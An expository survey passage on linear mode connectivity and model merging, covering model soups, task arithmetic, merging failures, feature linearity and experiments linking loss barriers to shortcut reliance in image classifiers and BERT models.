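The claim that fine-tunes share a basin goes back to a 2020 study by Neyshabur and colleagues of why pretraining helps image models with later tasks. In one series of experiments, they cut images into blocks and shuffled them, which breaks up the shapes of objects but keeps much of the low-level pixel statistics. They found that part of the benefit of pretraining came from those statistics rather than from reusing features. Repeated runs from the same pretrained weights ended in the same basin, had similar features and were close together in weight space. All of these similarities could result from the shared starting point, so finding them together doesn't show that one causes another.

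Two techniques soon put the shared basin to use. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups. The recipe is to fine-tune one checkpoint several times on the same task with different training settings, then average the weights. The average is often more accurate and more robust than the individual models, and it costs no more to run than one of them. Ilharco and colleagues' task arithmetic does something similar with models fine-tuned on different tasks. If w0 stands for the pretrained weights and τ1 to τn for the task vectors, then

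merged weights = w0 + λ·(τ1 + τ2 + … + τn).

Setting λ = 1/n gives the plain average of the models, but users normally tune λ. Subtracting a task vector removes most of the corresponding ability and leaves other abilities largely intact.

Merging results don't translate directly into loss barriers. With three or more models, the average is in the middle of the region they enclose, not on a line between any two of them, and a λ above 1/n can take the merged model outside that region. Researchers also compare the merged model with the specialist for each task, whereas a barrier is the excess loss over the endpoints' average. Suppose one of eight fine-tunes scores 90% on its own task and the other seven score 50% on it. Their average accuracy is 55%, so a merged model that scores 60% has lost a third of the specialist's accuracy but still beats the endpoints' average.

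### Too many tasks

Fine-tunes of one BERT checkpoint can fail to connect even if they trained on the same task, and trouble is common once a merge involves many tasks. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned several language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They then merged the eight versions of each model. Plain averaging had these effects on Qwen2.5-7B:

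| Task | Accuracy of the task's own fine-tune | Accuracy of the average of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 95.3% | 88.3% |
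| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9% | 19.7% |

The mean loss is 17.4% of the specialists' accuracy, but more than half of that comes from WNLI, and without it the mean is about 9%. The two worst results also look odd. WNLI has only two possible answers, so a model that had forgotten the task should score around 50%. On QQP, all five merging methods that Cao and colleagues tried gave exactly 63.2%, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer to every pair of questions. We can't tell from accuracy whether these models lost the features needed to recognise duplicate questions, or kept them and lost only the last step from features to answer.

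The results of these experiments depended heavily on the choice of tasks and little on the merging method. Cao and colleagues found the same with public LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, which they merged in 25 random groups of eight. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models on every task. These failures correlated strongly with differences between the models' internal representations, but hardly at all with conflicts between their weights, such as the share of weights that two task vectors push in opposite directions. So the geometry of the weights was a poor indicator of whether the models were compatible internally, even though they all came from the same checkpoint.

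### Too much training

Long training also makes models harder to merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP image model on eight tasks and the language model T5-Base on seven, with runs ranging from 2 to 2,048 steps. They then merged the models trained for the same number of steps.

| Fine-tunes | Merging method | Best accuracy (steps) | Accuracy at 2,048 steps |
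|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all weights | Plain average | 65.9% (2,048) | 65.9% |
| CLIP, all weights | Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256) | 69.8% |
| CLIP, LoRA | Plain average | 65.4% (128) | 60.3% |
| CLIP, LoRA | Task arithmetic | 67.0% (128) | 61.1% |
| T5-Base, all weights | Plain average | 65.2% (1,024) | 65.0% |
| T5-Base, all weights | Task arithmetic | 73.7% (256) | 70.1% |

Meanwhile the specialists kept improving. Those of the fully fine-tuned T5 went from 78.2% at 256 steps to 81.9% at 2,048.

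The rows for plain averaging matter most for connectivity, because the plain average is the only merged model in the table that is certain to lie between the fine-tuned models. With full fine-tuning, its score barely changed as training got longer. The drop appeared in task arithmetic, where λ can push the merged model beyond that region. Long training therefore harmed some merging without clearly breaking the connection between fully fine-tuned models. With LoRA, the plain average lost five points, but the LoRA runs also used a higher learning rate, by a factor of ten for CLIP and five for T5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of the learning rate.

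Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorisation. They ranked the CLIP training images by difficulty and found that after the first 100 steps the hardest tenth accounted for over half of the total loss. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models on each image dataset, leaving out different examples each time. An example's memorisation score is the models' average confidence in the right answer when trained with that example, minus their average confidence when trained without it. The score never exceeded 0.01 for easy images, but for the hardest ones it rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048. Merging undid much of this late learning, and the hardest 30% of images made up more than half of those that the specialists classified correctly but the merged models got wrong.

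This part of the account is convincing because the researchers varied which examples each model saw. They have weaker evidence for their further claim that memorisation does harm by making the weight changes conflict. Measures of conflict rose with training time, but so would almost anything else that accumulates during training. Cao and colleagues compared results across sets of tasks and found little connection between such measures and failed merges.

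Both studies used models trained on fixed examples with known answers, so neither settles what happens after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

### Merging models from the wild

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) took twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, merged random subsets, and scored the results on 16 general benchmarks. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their own base model, and the average fine-tune scored 1.1 points below it. Merging by task arithmetic, which in this set-up amounts to averaging, beat the base model for about half of the pairs and for every sampled group of six or more. Merging all twelve fine-tunes gave an average gain of 1.0 point over the base model.

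This is some evidence for connectivity, but averaging many models also moves the weights back towards the checkpoint. If twelve task vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, their average is 1/√12, or 29%, as long as each of them. An average of many unrelated fine-tunes is therefore close to the base model and unlikely to perform much worse than it. Only the extra point suggests that the fine-tunes contributed something useful in common or in combination.

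Two of the newer merging methods, which rework the directions of the combined update before adding it, moved the weights much further from the base model and lost 2.4 and 5.4 points when merging twelve fine-tunes. Hitit and colleagues suspect that these merges left the base model's basin. The scores are consistent with this, but they measured distances and not the loss along the path from the base model to the merged model.

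Whether fine-tuned models are connected therefore depends on how many there are, how long they were trained and what the test measures. A merged model can score very well on general benchmarks but fail on the tasks that the models it combines were fine-tuned for.

### Following the features along the line

A loss at the midpoint is a single number. The midpoint network also has activations at every layer, and these might bear any relation to the activations of the endpoints. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) found a remarkably simple one. Write h(w) for the activations of some layer in the network with weights w. Two networks a and b have Layerwise Linear Feature Connectivity if, for every layer and every point on the line between them,

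c·h(w(t)) = (1 − t)·h(a) + t·h(b)

for some positive number c. Blending the weights then has the same effect on the activations as blending the activations themselves, apart from their overall length.

To test this, the researchers fed each test image to both endpoint networks and the blended network, then computed the cosine similarity between the blended network's activations and the blend of the endpoints' activations. They did this a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the line. The networks were image classifiers of several designs. Some connected pairs were forked training runs like those of Frankle and colleagues, and others were independently trained networks whose neurons the researchers had reordered to match. In nearly all layers of both kinds of pair, the cosine similarity was close to 1. It was much lower for independently trained networks without reordering.

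A high cosine would mean little if a and b had nearly the same activations. Suppose their activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Their average then has a cosine of √((1 + 0.9)/2), or about 0.97, with each of them, so a blended network that copied one endpoint would score about 0.97 on the test. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured the similarity between a and b, and it was not close to 1. The endpoints represented the same images in noticeably different ways, and the blended network's activations fell between the two.

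This control changes what the finding means. Features that interpolate linearly need not be equal. A neuron could respond strongly to an image in one network and weakly in the other, and the finding would still hold as long as the blended network's response lay in between.

### Two conditions behind the pattern

The same paper identifies two conditions that together guarantee linear features in a network of ReLU neurons. Let H be the activations entering a layer and W the layer's weights. If the activations of the layer before already blend linearly, the blended network multiplies (1 − t)·Wa + t·Wb by (1 − t)·Ha + t·Hb. Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

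(1 − t)·Wa·Ha + t·Wb·Hb − t(1 − t)·(Wa − Wb)·(Ha − Hb).

The first two terms are the blend that linear features require, and the last term is the error. The error is zero if (Wa − Wb)·(Ha − Hb) = 0, a condition that Zhou and colleagues call commutativity. The two networks can then differ in both weights and features, as long as the weight difference maps the feature difference to zero.

The result then passes through ReLU, which doesn't usually preserve averages. If a neuron's input is 3 in one network and −1 in the other, ReLU of the average is 1, but the average of the two ReLU outputs is 1.5. With inputs of 3 and 1, both values are 2. The mismatch arises only when a neuron's input is positive in one network and negative in the other. The second condition, weak additivity, rules this out. If both conditions hold in every layer, linearity is preserved through to the output.

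Zhou and colleagues found that both conditions held approximately for their connected pairs. Weak additivity is the more relevant of the two to shared mechanisms. If it holds exactly, no neuron receives a positive input for an image in one network and a negative input in the other, which is a real similarity in how the networks process the image. But it doesn't restrict how strongly the neuron responds. An input of 3 in one network and 0 in the other satisfies the condition.

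Commutativity depends partly on how much the two models differ. The error term multiplies the difference in weights by the difference in features, so if each differs by a tenth, the error is around a hundredth of the layer's output. Lightly fine-tuned models should therefore satisfy the condition whatever they have learned. In the image classifiers, the differences were often large but the error term was still tiny, so small differences can't fully explain the result there.

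Linear features also imply connectivity. If the linearity holds at the output, a network on the line can misclassify only images that at least one endpoint gets wrong, as in the linear regime. The reverse implication, from connected losses to linear features, was observed in the networks in these experiments but is not a theorem.

### Models fine-tuned on different tasks

Forked training runs keep learning from the same data, whereas fine-tuned models often learn from different data. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, repeated the cosine test on models that shared a checkpoint but had trained on different tasks. In one set-up, a network first learned upright handwritten digits, and each copy then learned digits rotated by a different angle. In another, a ResNet-18 learned five classes of photographs, and each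 copy then learned five new ones. The cosines again approached 1, and the endpoints' activations again differed. The blended activations also had about the right length, so c was close to 1 and could be dropped from the equation. Zhou and colleagues call this stronger property Cross-Task Linearity.

They present it as holding where linear mode connectivity fails, but whether connectivity fails depends on how it is defined. Their definition requires the endpoints to have roughly equal losses, which two models fine-tuned on different tasks rarely do. Another definition compares the loss along the path with a weighted average of the endpoint losses. Under that definition there is no conflict, because outputs that blend linearly leave no barrier when the loss is convex in the outputs. In these experiments, the loss may differ between the two models without there being a barrier between them.

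Cross-Task Linearity gives an explanation of why merging works when it does. For model soups, it implies that averaging the weights of several models has about the same effect as averaging their activations at every layer, and therefore their outputs. This fits the observation that the accuracy of a soup rises and falls with the accuracy of an ensemble, which runs all the models and averages their outputs. For task arithmetic with two task vectors, it gives

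h(w0 + λ(τ1 + τ2)) ≈ ½·h(w0 + 2λτ1) + ½·h(w0 + 2λτ2).

The merged model's activations are the average of the activations in two models, each with one task vector at double strength. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for the direction and length of the activations in fine-tuned image transformers and T5 models.

The researchers then varied the training to see where the property comes from. It grew stronger with more pretraining and with fine-tuning data that was more like the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks had little effect. The researchers adjusted that similarity by replacing part of one dataset with examples from the other. Models that had learned nearly the same thing blended about as well as models that had learned quite different things, which makes it hard to infer shared mechanisms from linear features. The test mainly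 detects what the models inherited from pretraining and is hardly affected by what they learned afterward.

The researchers conjecture that, near a pretrained checkpoint, a network's features are roughly a linear function of its weights. This resembles the linear regime, except that the claim covers the features of every layer. Their theoretical analysis links this property to a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the models, the same conditions that make connectivity easy to achieve.

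### Removing what doesn't add up

The approximation leaves a small remainder. If merges fail because features don't combine linearly, that remainder should be the cause, and removing it should repair the merge. Zhu (2026) tested this in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using LoRA fine-tunes for six purposes, including mathematics, code and safety.

The method compares four models on the same prompt: the base model, one with task vector A, one with task vector B, and the merged model with both. At each layer the cross-term is

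I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base).

Suppose one activation is 10 in the base model, 12 in model A and 13 in model B. If the two changes added up, it would be 15 in the merged model. If it is 15.5 instead, the cross-term is 0.5. Zhu could erase the cross-term by subtracting it from the merged model's activations during a run, which leaves the base activations plus the two separate changes.

Cross-Task Linearity held well across the pairs of tasks, with cosines between 0.93 and 0.98. But the cosines were too uniform to distinguish the merges that went well from those that didn't. Code and safety disturbed each other's outputs about twice as much as code and mathematics did, and the cosines did not reflect this difference.

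The cross-term had some influence on the output. When Zhu erased it at block 25 of the model's 28, the measured gap between the code and safety merge's next-word predictions and those simple addition would give shrank by 56%. Erasing it early had no effect, because the later blocks rebuilt it to at least 99% of its original size and in nearly the same direction. The cross-term keeps arising from the way each layer processes the two separate changes, and isn't stored anywhere in the model.

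Erasing the cross-term did not rescue merges that had collapsed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, erasing all of it at the last position tested did not change the failed merge's score on code in any of the three training runs. Adding an equal amount of it instead lowered the score from 0.40 to 0, so the test could detect an effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, which collapsed under a different set-up, erasure recovered at most 4% of the loss. Erasing the cross-term at every position in the text didn't help either. Every attempt fell short of the criteria for a successful repair, which Zhu had set before collecting the data. The evidence from the larger model is weaker because only one of its three training runs met the criterion for collapse.

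After erasure, the merged model's activations at the chosen layer are exactly the sum of the two fine-tunes' contributions, but the merge still fails, so the problem must be in the contributions themselves. Each shifts the activations in a way that suits its own task, but the combined shift doesn't suit either task.

Simple geometry supports the same conclusion. If two models' activations for an input are a distance Δ apart, then even if they combine perfectly linearly, their average is still Δ/2 from each. Cao and colleagues derive a general limit of Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)) for the squared distance in d dimensions. With d = 1 this is Δ²/4, the squared distance from the midpoint to each of two models on a line. The limit approaches Δ²/2 in high dimensions, but that is the worst case, in which many models are all equally far apart. For two models, the midpoint achieves Δ²/4 in any number of dimensions.

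Zhu also tested which measurements identify the better of several merging methods. The output's deviation from simple addition did not. The difference between the merged model's activations and those of the fine-tunes ranked the methods correctly in both model sizes, in line with Cao and colleagues' correlations. The size of the non-additive part of the activations did too, but removing the cross-term repaired nothing, which suggests that the non-additive part tracks the failure without causing it.

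Zhu found that 75% to 90% of the cross-term that seemed to arise within a block was rounding error from the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used to run language models. Rounding error could also distort other comparisons between fine-tunes of one checkpoint, because the differences between them can be small enough for this to happen.

### Shared coordinates without a shared computation

Averaging works only if a given direction in the activations plays much the same role in each model. The swapped-neuron network failed at the midpoint because its two versions did not meet this condition, although they computed the same function in the same way. When fine-tuned models average well, their later layers must be able to use a mixture of both models' activations.

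Stitching tests this more directly. It feeds activations from the early layers of one network into the later layers of another. This normally requires a trained layer to translate between them, but in 2023 experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that networks with linear features could be stitched without one. In the 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations of two fine-tuned image transformers at the ninth block and passed them to the remaining layers of the pretrained model. Those layers could perform both tasks from the averaged activations, but only one model's task from that model's activations alone.

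This supports part of the first step from connected weights to transferable interpretability findings. If the later layers of one model can use another model's activations without translation, a probe trained on one model may also work on the other. It is much weaker evidence about which components carry out the computation.

Two models can share coordinates and still compute their outputs very differently. One example is a network that outputs the sum of two ReLU neurons. In model a, neuron 1 copies the input x1 and neuron 2 receives nothing. In model b, neuron 1 receives nothing and neuron 2 copies x2. In the training data, x1 and x2 always equal the target, which is positive.

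| Input (x1, x2) | Neurons and output of a | Neurons and output of b | Neurons and output at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), as in training | (2, 0), output 2 | (0, 2), output 2 | (1, 1), output 2 |
| (2, 0), never in training | (2, 0), output 2 | (0, 0), output 0 | (1, 0), output 1 |

The two models in this pair rely on different inputs and have no working neuron in common, yet they pass every test in this section. The loss on the training data is zero along the whole line between them. On both inputs, the midpoint's activations are exactly the average of the endpoints' activations. Commutativity and weak additivity hold exactly, and stitching the first layer of a to the output of b works perfectly.

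Someone who examined the midpoint network's internals would find both pathways, each at half strength, and might wrongly conclude that each parent had both. Testing on the training data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two inputs always agree there. The bottom row of the table reveals it, using one example where they disagree.

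## Experiments with planted shortcuts and diagnostic test sets

A model that relies on a shortcut can perform as well on ordinary data as one that doesn't, so researchers need inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer to tell them apart. Some researchers plant an artificial shortcut in the training images and later move or remove it. Others use diagnostic test sets, with examples written to detect a known shortcut. Two studies from 2022 compared the results of such tests with the loss along the straight line between the models' weights.

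### A box that gives away the label

Lubana and colleagues started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. In a chosen share of the training images they drew a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depended on the class. Finding the box is much easier than recognising a cat, and neural networks tend to learn the easiest cue that works. The researchers then tested each model on four versions of the test images:

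| Test set | Photograph | Box | What high accuracy indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | Matches the label | Matches the label | The model uses the photograph, the box or both |
| Without cue | Matches the label | Absent | The model can use the photograph when there is no box |
| Randomised cue | Matches the label | Random position | The model uses the photograph even when the box disagrees |
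| Randomised image | Random | Matches the label | The model follows the box |

They built two more datasets in the same way. In one, the colour and position of a box together indicated which of 100 classes an image belonged to. In the other, called Dominoes, each photograph was attached to a picture of a piece of clothing that always went with the photograph's class.

The test sets apply the definition of mechanistic similarity as shared invariances. Randomising the box or the photograph is an intervention on one attribute, and two models are similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. Lubana and colleagues also prove that testing attributes one at a time is enough, because a model is invariant to two single-attribute interventions together if and only if it is invariant to each one separately.

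### Fine-tuning that leaves the shortcut in place

Lubana and colleagues first compared two separately trained networks, one trained on images with boxes and the other on images without. They could connect the two with a curved low-loss path but not a straight one, even after reordering the neurons. Loss along the curved path stayed low only on the kind of data they had used to find it. On the counterfactual test sets, the networks along the path behaved differently from one another.

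The next experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained a network on images with boxes, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on the same kind of images without boxes. The result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a small or medium rate, the fine-tuned model stayed linearly connected to its parent on images with boxes, and it responded to the four test sets much as its parent did. At a large rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model no longer used the box.

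The one exception was when every image in the original training contained a box. Even a small learning rate then produced a barrier and a change in behaviour. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a parent model had never learned to use the photographs, so fine-tuning had to change the mechanism.

In these runs, connected models behaved alike and disconnected models behaved differently. This would be expected if connectivity indicated shared mechanisms, but the learning rate could also explain both results. Small steps keep the weights near their starting point, which tends to preserve both a low-loss line and the model's behaviour. The fine-tuning data also put little pressure on the models to change. Following boxes is never penalised on images without boxes, so a model can learn the new data perfectly and keep the shortcut. Finally, each pair was a parent and its own fine-tune. Two fine-tunes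 pushed towards different cues would be a harder test of the inference.

### Using a barrier to remove the shortcut

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, a developer might remove a shortcut by deliberately creating a barrier. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a method called connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). They trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, 60% of which had boxes, and then fine-tuned it on only 2,500 images without boxes. The accuracies in per cent were:

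| Method | Without cue | With cue | Randomised cue | Randomised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CBFT without the barrier loss | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |

After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, the model has learned to recognise the photographs but follows the box whenever there is one. It gets about three in four images without boxes right, so testing on those images alone doesn't reveal the problem. When the box is in a random position, accuracy drops to 23.6%. When the photograph is random and only the box is informative, the model gives the answer that the box indicates 83.4% of the time.

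The CBFT model scores between 71.5% and 74.1% whether the box is absent, correct or misplaced. With a random photograph it scores 8.75%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on clean images is only 1.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Training a new network from scratch on the 2,500 clean images also avoids the shortcut, but that network reaches only 47.5% accuracy.

CBFT adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images. One is the barrier loss:

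barrier loss = average over t of |1 − L(w(t))|.

Here w(t) is a point on the straight line between the pretrained weights and the weights being trained, and L is the loss on images with boxes. The method picks t at random, most often near the middle of the line. Minimising this term pushes the loss on the line towards 1, where the model typically gives the right class a probability of about 37%. Without this target, training could keep raising the loss forever, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The other term, the invariance loss, pulls the last hidden layer's average activations for each class on images with boxes towards those on images without boxes, and vice versa.

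The barrier loss pushes a model away from its old solution but doesn't determine which new one it reaches. When Lubana and colleagues dropped the invariance loss on Dominoes, some models still relied on the shortcut, but in reverse, avoiding the answer that the clothing picture indicated. In one set of runs, accuracy was 71.3% without the clothing picture and 20.1% with the picture that matched the correct answer.

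How much the barrier loss contributed depended on the dataset. In the CIFAR-10 runs above, CBFT without it still scored 69.3% with randomised boxes, so the invariance loss alone produced much of the improvement. In the corresponding runs with 100 classes, removing the barrier loss cut that score from 36.4% to 17.5%. Even with the full method, the 100-class models still relied considerably on the box, following it on 46.0% of randomised images when 90% of the pretraining images had boxes.

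The table also shows a weakness in the all-or-nothing definition of mechanistic similarity. Ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate and CBFT without the barrier loss both produce models that get worse when either the box or the photograph is randomised. Neither model is invariant to either intervention, so under this definition they count as mechanistically similar. But one follows the box on 83.4% of randomised images and the other on 24.4%, so the size of the drop is more informative than whether there is one.

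### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if they stay disconnected even after neuron reordering. This is equivalent to claiming that mechanistically similar models can always be connected after reordering. Transferring an interpretability finding between models requires the converse, that connected models are mechanistically similar, which could be false even if the conjecture is true.

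*A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, a 2022 workshop paper, also defines mechanistic similarity by shared invariances. Its abstract presents the converse as a result, stating that linearly connected models are mechanistically similar. Lubana and colleagues are more careful in their 2023 conference paper, writing that their claims "do not preclude possible linear connectivity of mechanistically dissimilar models". They point out that a straight line can join any two solutions of a system of linear equations, whichever inputs the solutions use, but describe such exceptions as mainly theoretical.

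Their appendix contains a proof for a simple network, and it actually supports a restricted form of the converse. The network has one hidden layer of N neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/N)·[ReLU(w1·x) + … + ReLU(wN·x)].

Suppose two such networks, and every network on the line between them, fit the training data perfectly. If a neuron's input on a training example is positive in one network and negative in the other, its output in a network between them is lower than the corresponding weighted average of its two outputs, as in Zhou and colleagues' analysis of linear features. Every neuron has the same positive output weight, so these shortfalls can't cancel. The network in between would then have too low an output to fit the data perfectly, so the two original networks must satisfy weak additivity on every training example.

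The attributes that networks use can differ in complexity. One threshold separates the two classes for the simplest attribute, but for a more complex one the classes alternate along a scale, so a network needs several thresholds. Lubana and colleagues argue that neurons in a network that uses the complex attribute switch on for a different share of inputs than neurons in a network that uses the simple one, so no reordering of the neurons can make the two networks match. Two networks that rely on attributes of different complexity therefore can't be linearly connected.

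Equivalently, connected networks of this kind must rely on attributes of equal complexity. That would be useful, because shortcuts are often simpler than the cues a developer wants a model to use. But it doesn't prove the conjecture, which is that networks that can't be connected use different mechanisms. Proving that would require showing that networks using the same attributes always have neurons that can be matched. The support for this comes from experiments in which networks with 512 hidden neurons could be connected when they relied on the same attribute, though some pairs needed their neurons reordered first.

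The restricted converse depends heavily on the simple set-up. Networks normally have both positive and negative output weights, so shortfalls from some neurons can cancel excesses from others. The converse also leaves out attributes of equal complexity, such as the two inputs in the two-weight example. Lubana and colleagues dismiss that case because, they argue, gradient descent would learn all equally simple attributes together, so a network that used only one of them would rarely arise. But this assumes a single training set in which all of those attributes predict the label. Two fine-tuned models may have been trained on different datasets, with one attribute useful in the first and another in the second.

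Retraining only the last layer gives a counterexample in a realistic network. The original and retrained models have identical hidden features and differ only in how the last layer uses them. Their outputs are linear in that layer's weights, so the convexity argument for linear models applies and rules out a loss barrier between them on any dataset, whatever the new layer has learned. Yet the new layer can change behaviour considerably. In the table above, the retrained model followed the box on 57.1% of randomised images, compared with 90.1% for fine-tuning at the small rate, which probably left the model closer to the original.

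Barez and colleagues write in their survey that a loss barrier between two checkpoints suggests that their mechanisms differ, but they too conclude that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

### BERT models that fall into clusters

Planted boxes give researchers control but are artificial. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for different mechanisms that arise naturally. They used the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset, and fine-tuned 100 more to detect duplicate questions in the QQP dataset. Within each set, the models differed only in the random seed.

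Each task has a matching diagnostic set. HANS contains sentence pairs in which both sentences use the same words but the first doesn't imply the second, such as the pair about the doctor and the lawyer. PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order, often with a different meaning. A model that judges by word overlap does badly on both sets.

To compare two models, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at eleven points on the line between them, using 512 ordinary validation examples. They summarised each line by its convexity gap, which is the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the line:

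convexity gap(a, b) = maximum of barrier(p, q) over all points p and q on the line from a to b.

The convexity gap can detect humps in the loss that the ordinary barrier misses. Suppose the loss along a line is 0.40, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.40 at five evenly spaced points. The loss never exceeds its value at the endpoints, so the ordinary barrier is 0. But between the two low points it rises from 0.20 to 0.35, which gives a convexity gap of 0.15. Averaging fine-tuned models often improves them, so such a hump can easily lie below the endpoints' loss.

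Juneja and colleagues then clustered together models with small gaps between them. For each task, the models formed one larger and one smaller cluster. The table gives each cluster's average score and standard deviation. The QQP scores are F1, which penalizes both missed duplicates and false alarms.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary accuracy | 84.4% ± 0.2 | 83.9% ± 0.2 |
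| HANS, pairs with the same words | 30.1% ± 11.0 | 9.6% ± 3.3 |
| QQP, ordinary F1 | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 0.2 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 42.4 ± 0.4 |

On MNLI, the loss on ordinary sentences separated twelve models from the rest, and all twelve relied strongly on word overlap, even though the researchers had not used HANS to form the clusters. The researchers also tried to reorder the neurons, but according to the method from Git Re-Basin they were already in matching order, so neuron order is unlikely to explain the barriers.

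Longer training did not usually move a model from one cluster to the other. Juneja and colleagues tracked the QQP models during fine-tuning and found that some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. The convexity gap might therefore give an early warning of a bad strategy. It also works on training examples, so a developer wouldn't need a separate test set.

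These results mainly show that disconnected models tend to behave differently. Connected models behave alike only if the spread within their cluster is small, and in the larger MNLI cluster it was wide. HANS scores there had a standard deviation of 11 points, so two models picked at random would typically differ by about 12 points. The lines between models in this cluster weren't all perfectly flat, and models nearer the boundary behaved more like those on the other side, so the convexity gap was somewhat predictive within the cluster too. But membership in the larger cluster was a poor guide to how well a model handled word order.

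Behaviour can also change along a line that has no barrier. Between two of the models that relied most on word overlap, the loss on HANS was much lower in the middle than at either end. Accuracy didn't consistently rise as the loss fell, so part of the drop in loss probably came from the blended models being less confident in their wrong answers.

### Shortcuts or just worse models?

Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters differ in ordinary accuracy as well as in strategy. The smaller cluster may simply contain models that do worse on everything. This is hard to rule out for QQP, where the gap between clusters is seven times the larger cluster's standard deviation on ordinary scores but only 2.4 times on PAWS-QQP. The ordinary score was also the better predictor of convexity gaps, and the researchers concede that word overlap may not correctly describe what separates the clusters.

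The evidence is stronger on MNLI. Another part of HANS tests whether a model wrongly assumes that a sentence implies every clause inside it. For example, "If the judge resigned, the lawyer wept" doesn't imply that the judge resigned. Models that did well on these pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster and to have lower ordinary accuracy, so overall model quality can't easily explain the result. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster had learned to use sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while those in the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered bags of words.

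The convexity gap may be unnecessary, since grouping the models by the plain distance between their weights also produced clear clusters that predicted performance on HANS. The ordinary loss barrier predicted that performance less well than either measure. Distance might matter in itself, or it might only reflect basins that keep the two groups apart. These explanations are hard to separate with models from a single training recipe.

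The pattern did not extend to every model or training method. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. The convexity gaps were about as large as before, but the models formed no clear clusters and did much better on HANS. When the researchers trained only BERT's final classifier first and then fine-tuned the rest, most of the clustering disappeared. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 BERT models was disconnected from the others. It scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources, which suggests that models outside the main basin don't always generalize worse, although a single model is weak evidence.

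### Tests on later language models

Juneja and colleagues suggested that longer pretraining might explain why RoBERTa had no clusters. The closest follow-up is *The Butterfly Effect*, by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025). They made two copies of a model, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, so any difference at the end came from that change. The models they fine-tuned included versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on school mathematics problems.

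Longer pretraining did not reliably keep fine-tunes in one basin. On two of the five tasks used to fine-tune BERT, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers, and OLMo also became less stable with more pretraining in some settings. The researchers speculate that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes fragile when fine-tuned. The very long pretraining of modern models therefore doesn't guarantee that their fine-tunes will be connected.

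Kwok and colleagues also found little or no correlation between barriers and weight distance among their BERT fine-tunes, although the correlation was clearer for OLMo. So weight distance can't always substitute for measuring the barrier, though it nearly could in Juneja and colleagues' study. Kwok and colleagues compared their models' internal activations but did not test which strategies the models had learned. They found that even networks with no barrier between them did not have identical representations.

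*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) measures both connectivity and a diagnostic skill. The model is an encoder that returns a decision in a single pass, and the fine-tunes in each pair differed only in random seed. One pair had a small barrier of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Another pair, trained with randomised names, had almost none (0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 0.8). This training was meant to improve accuracy after swapping names, which stayed between 82.3% and 86.0% all along the line between the two models.

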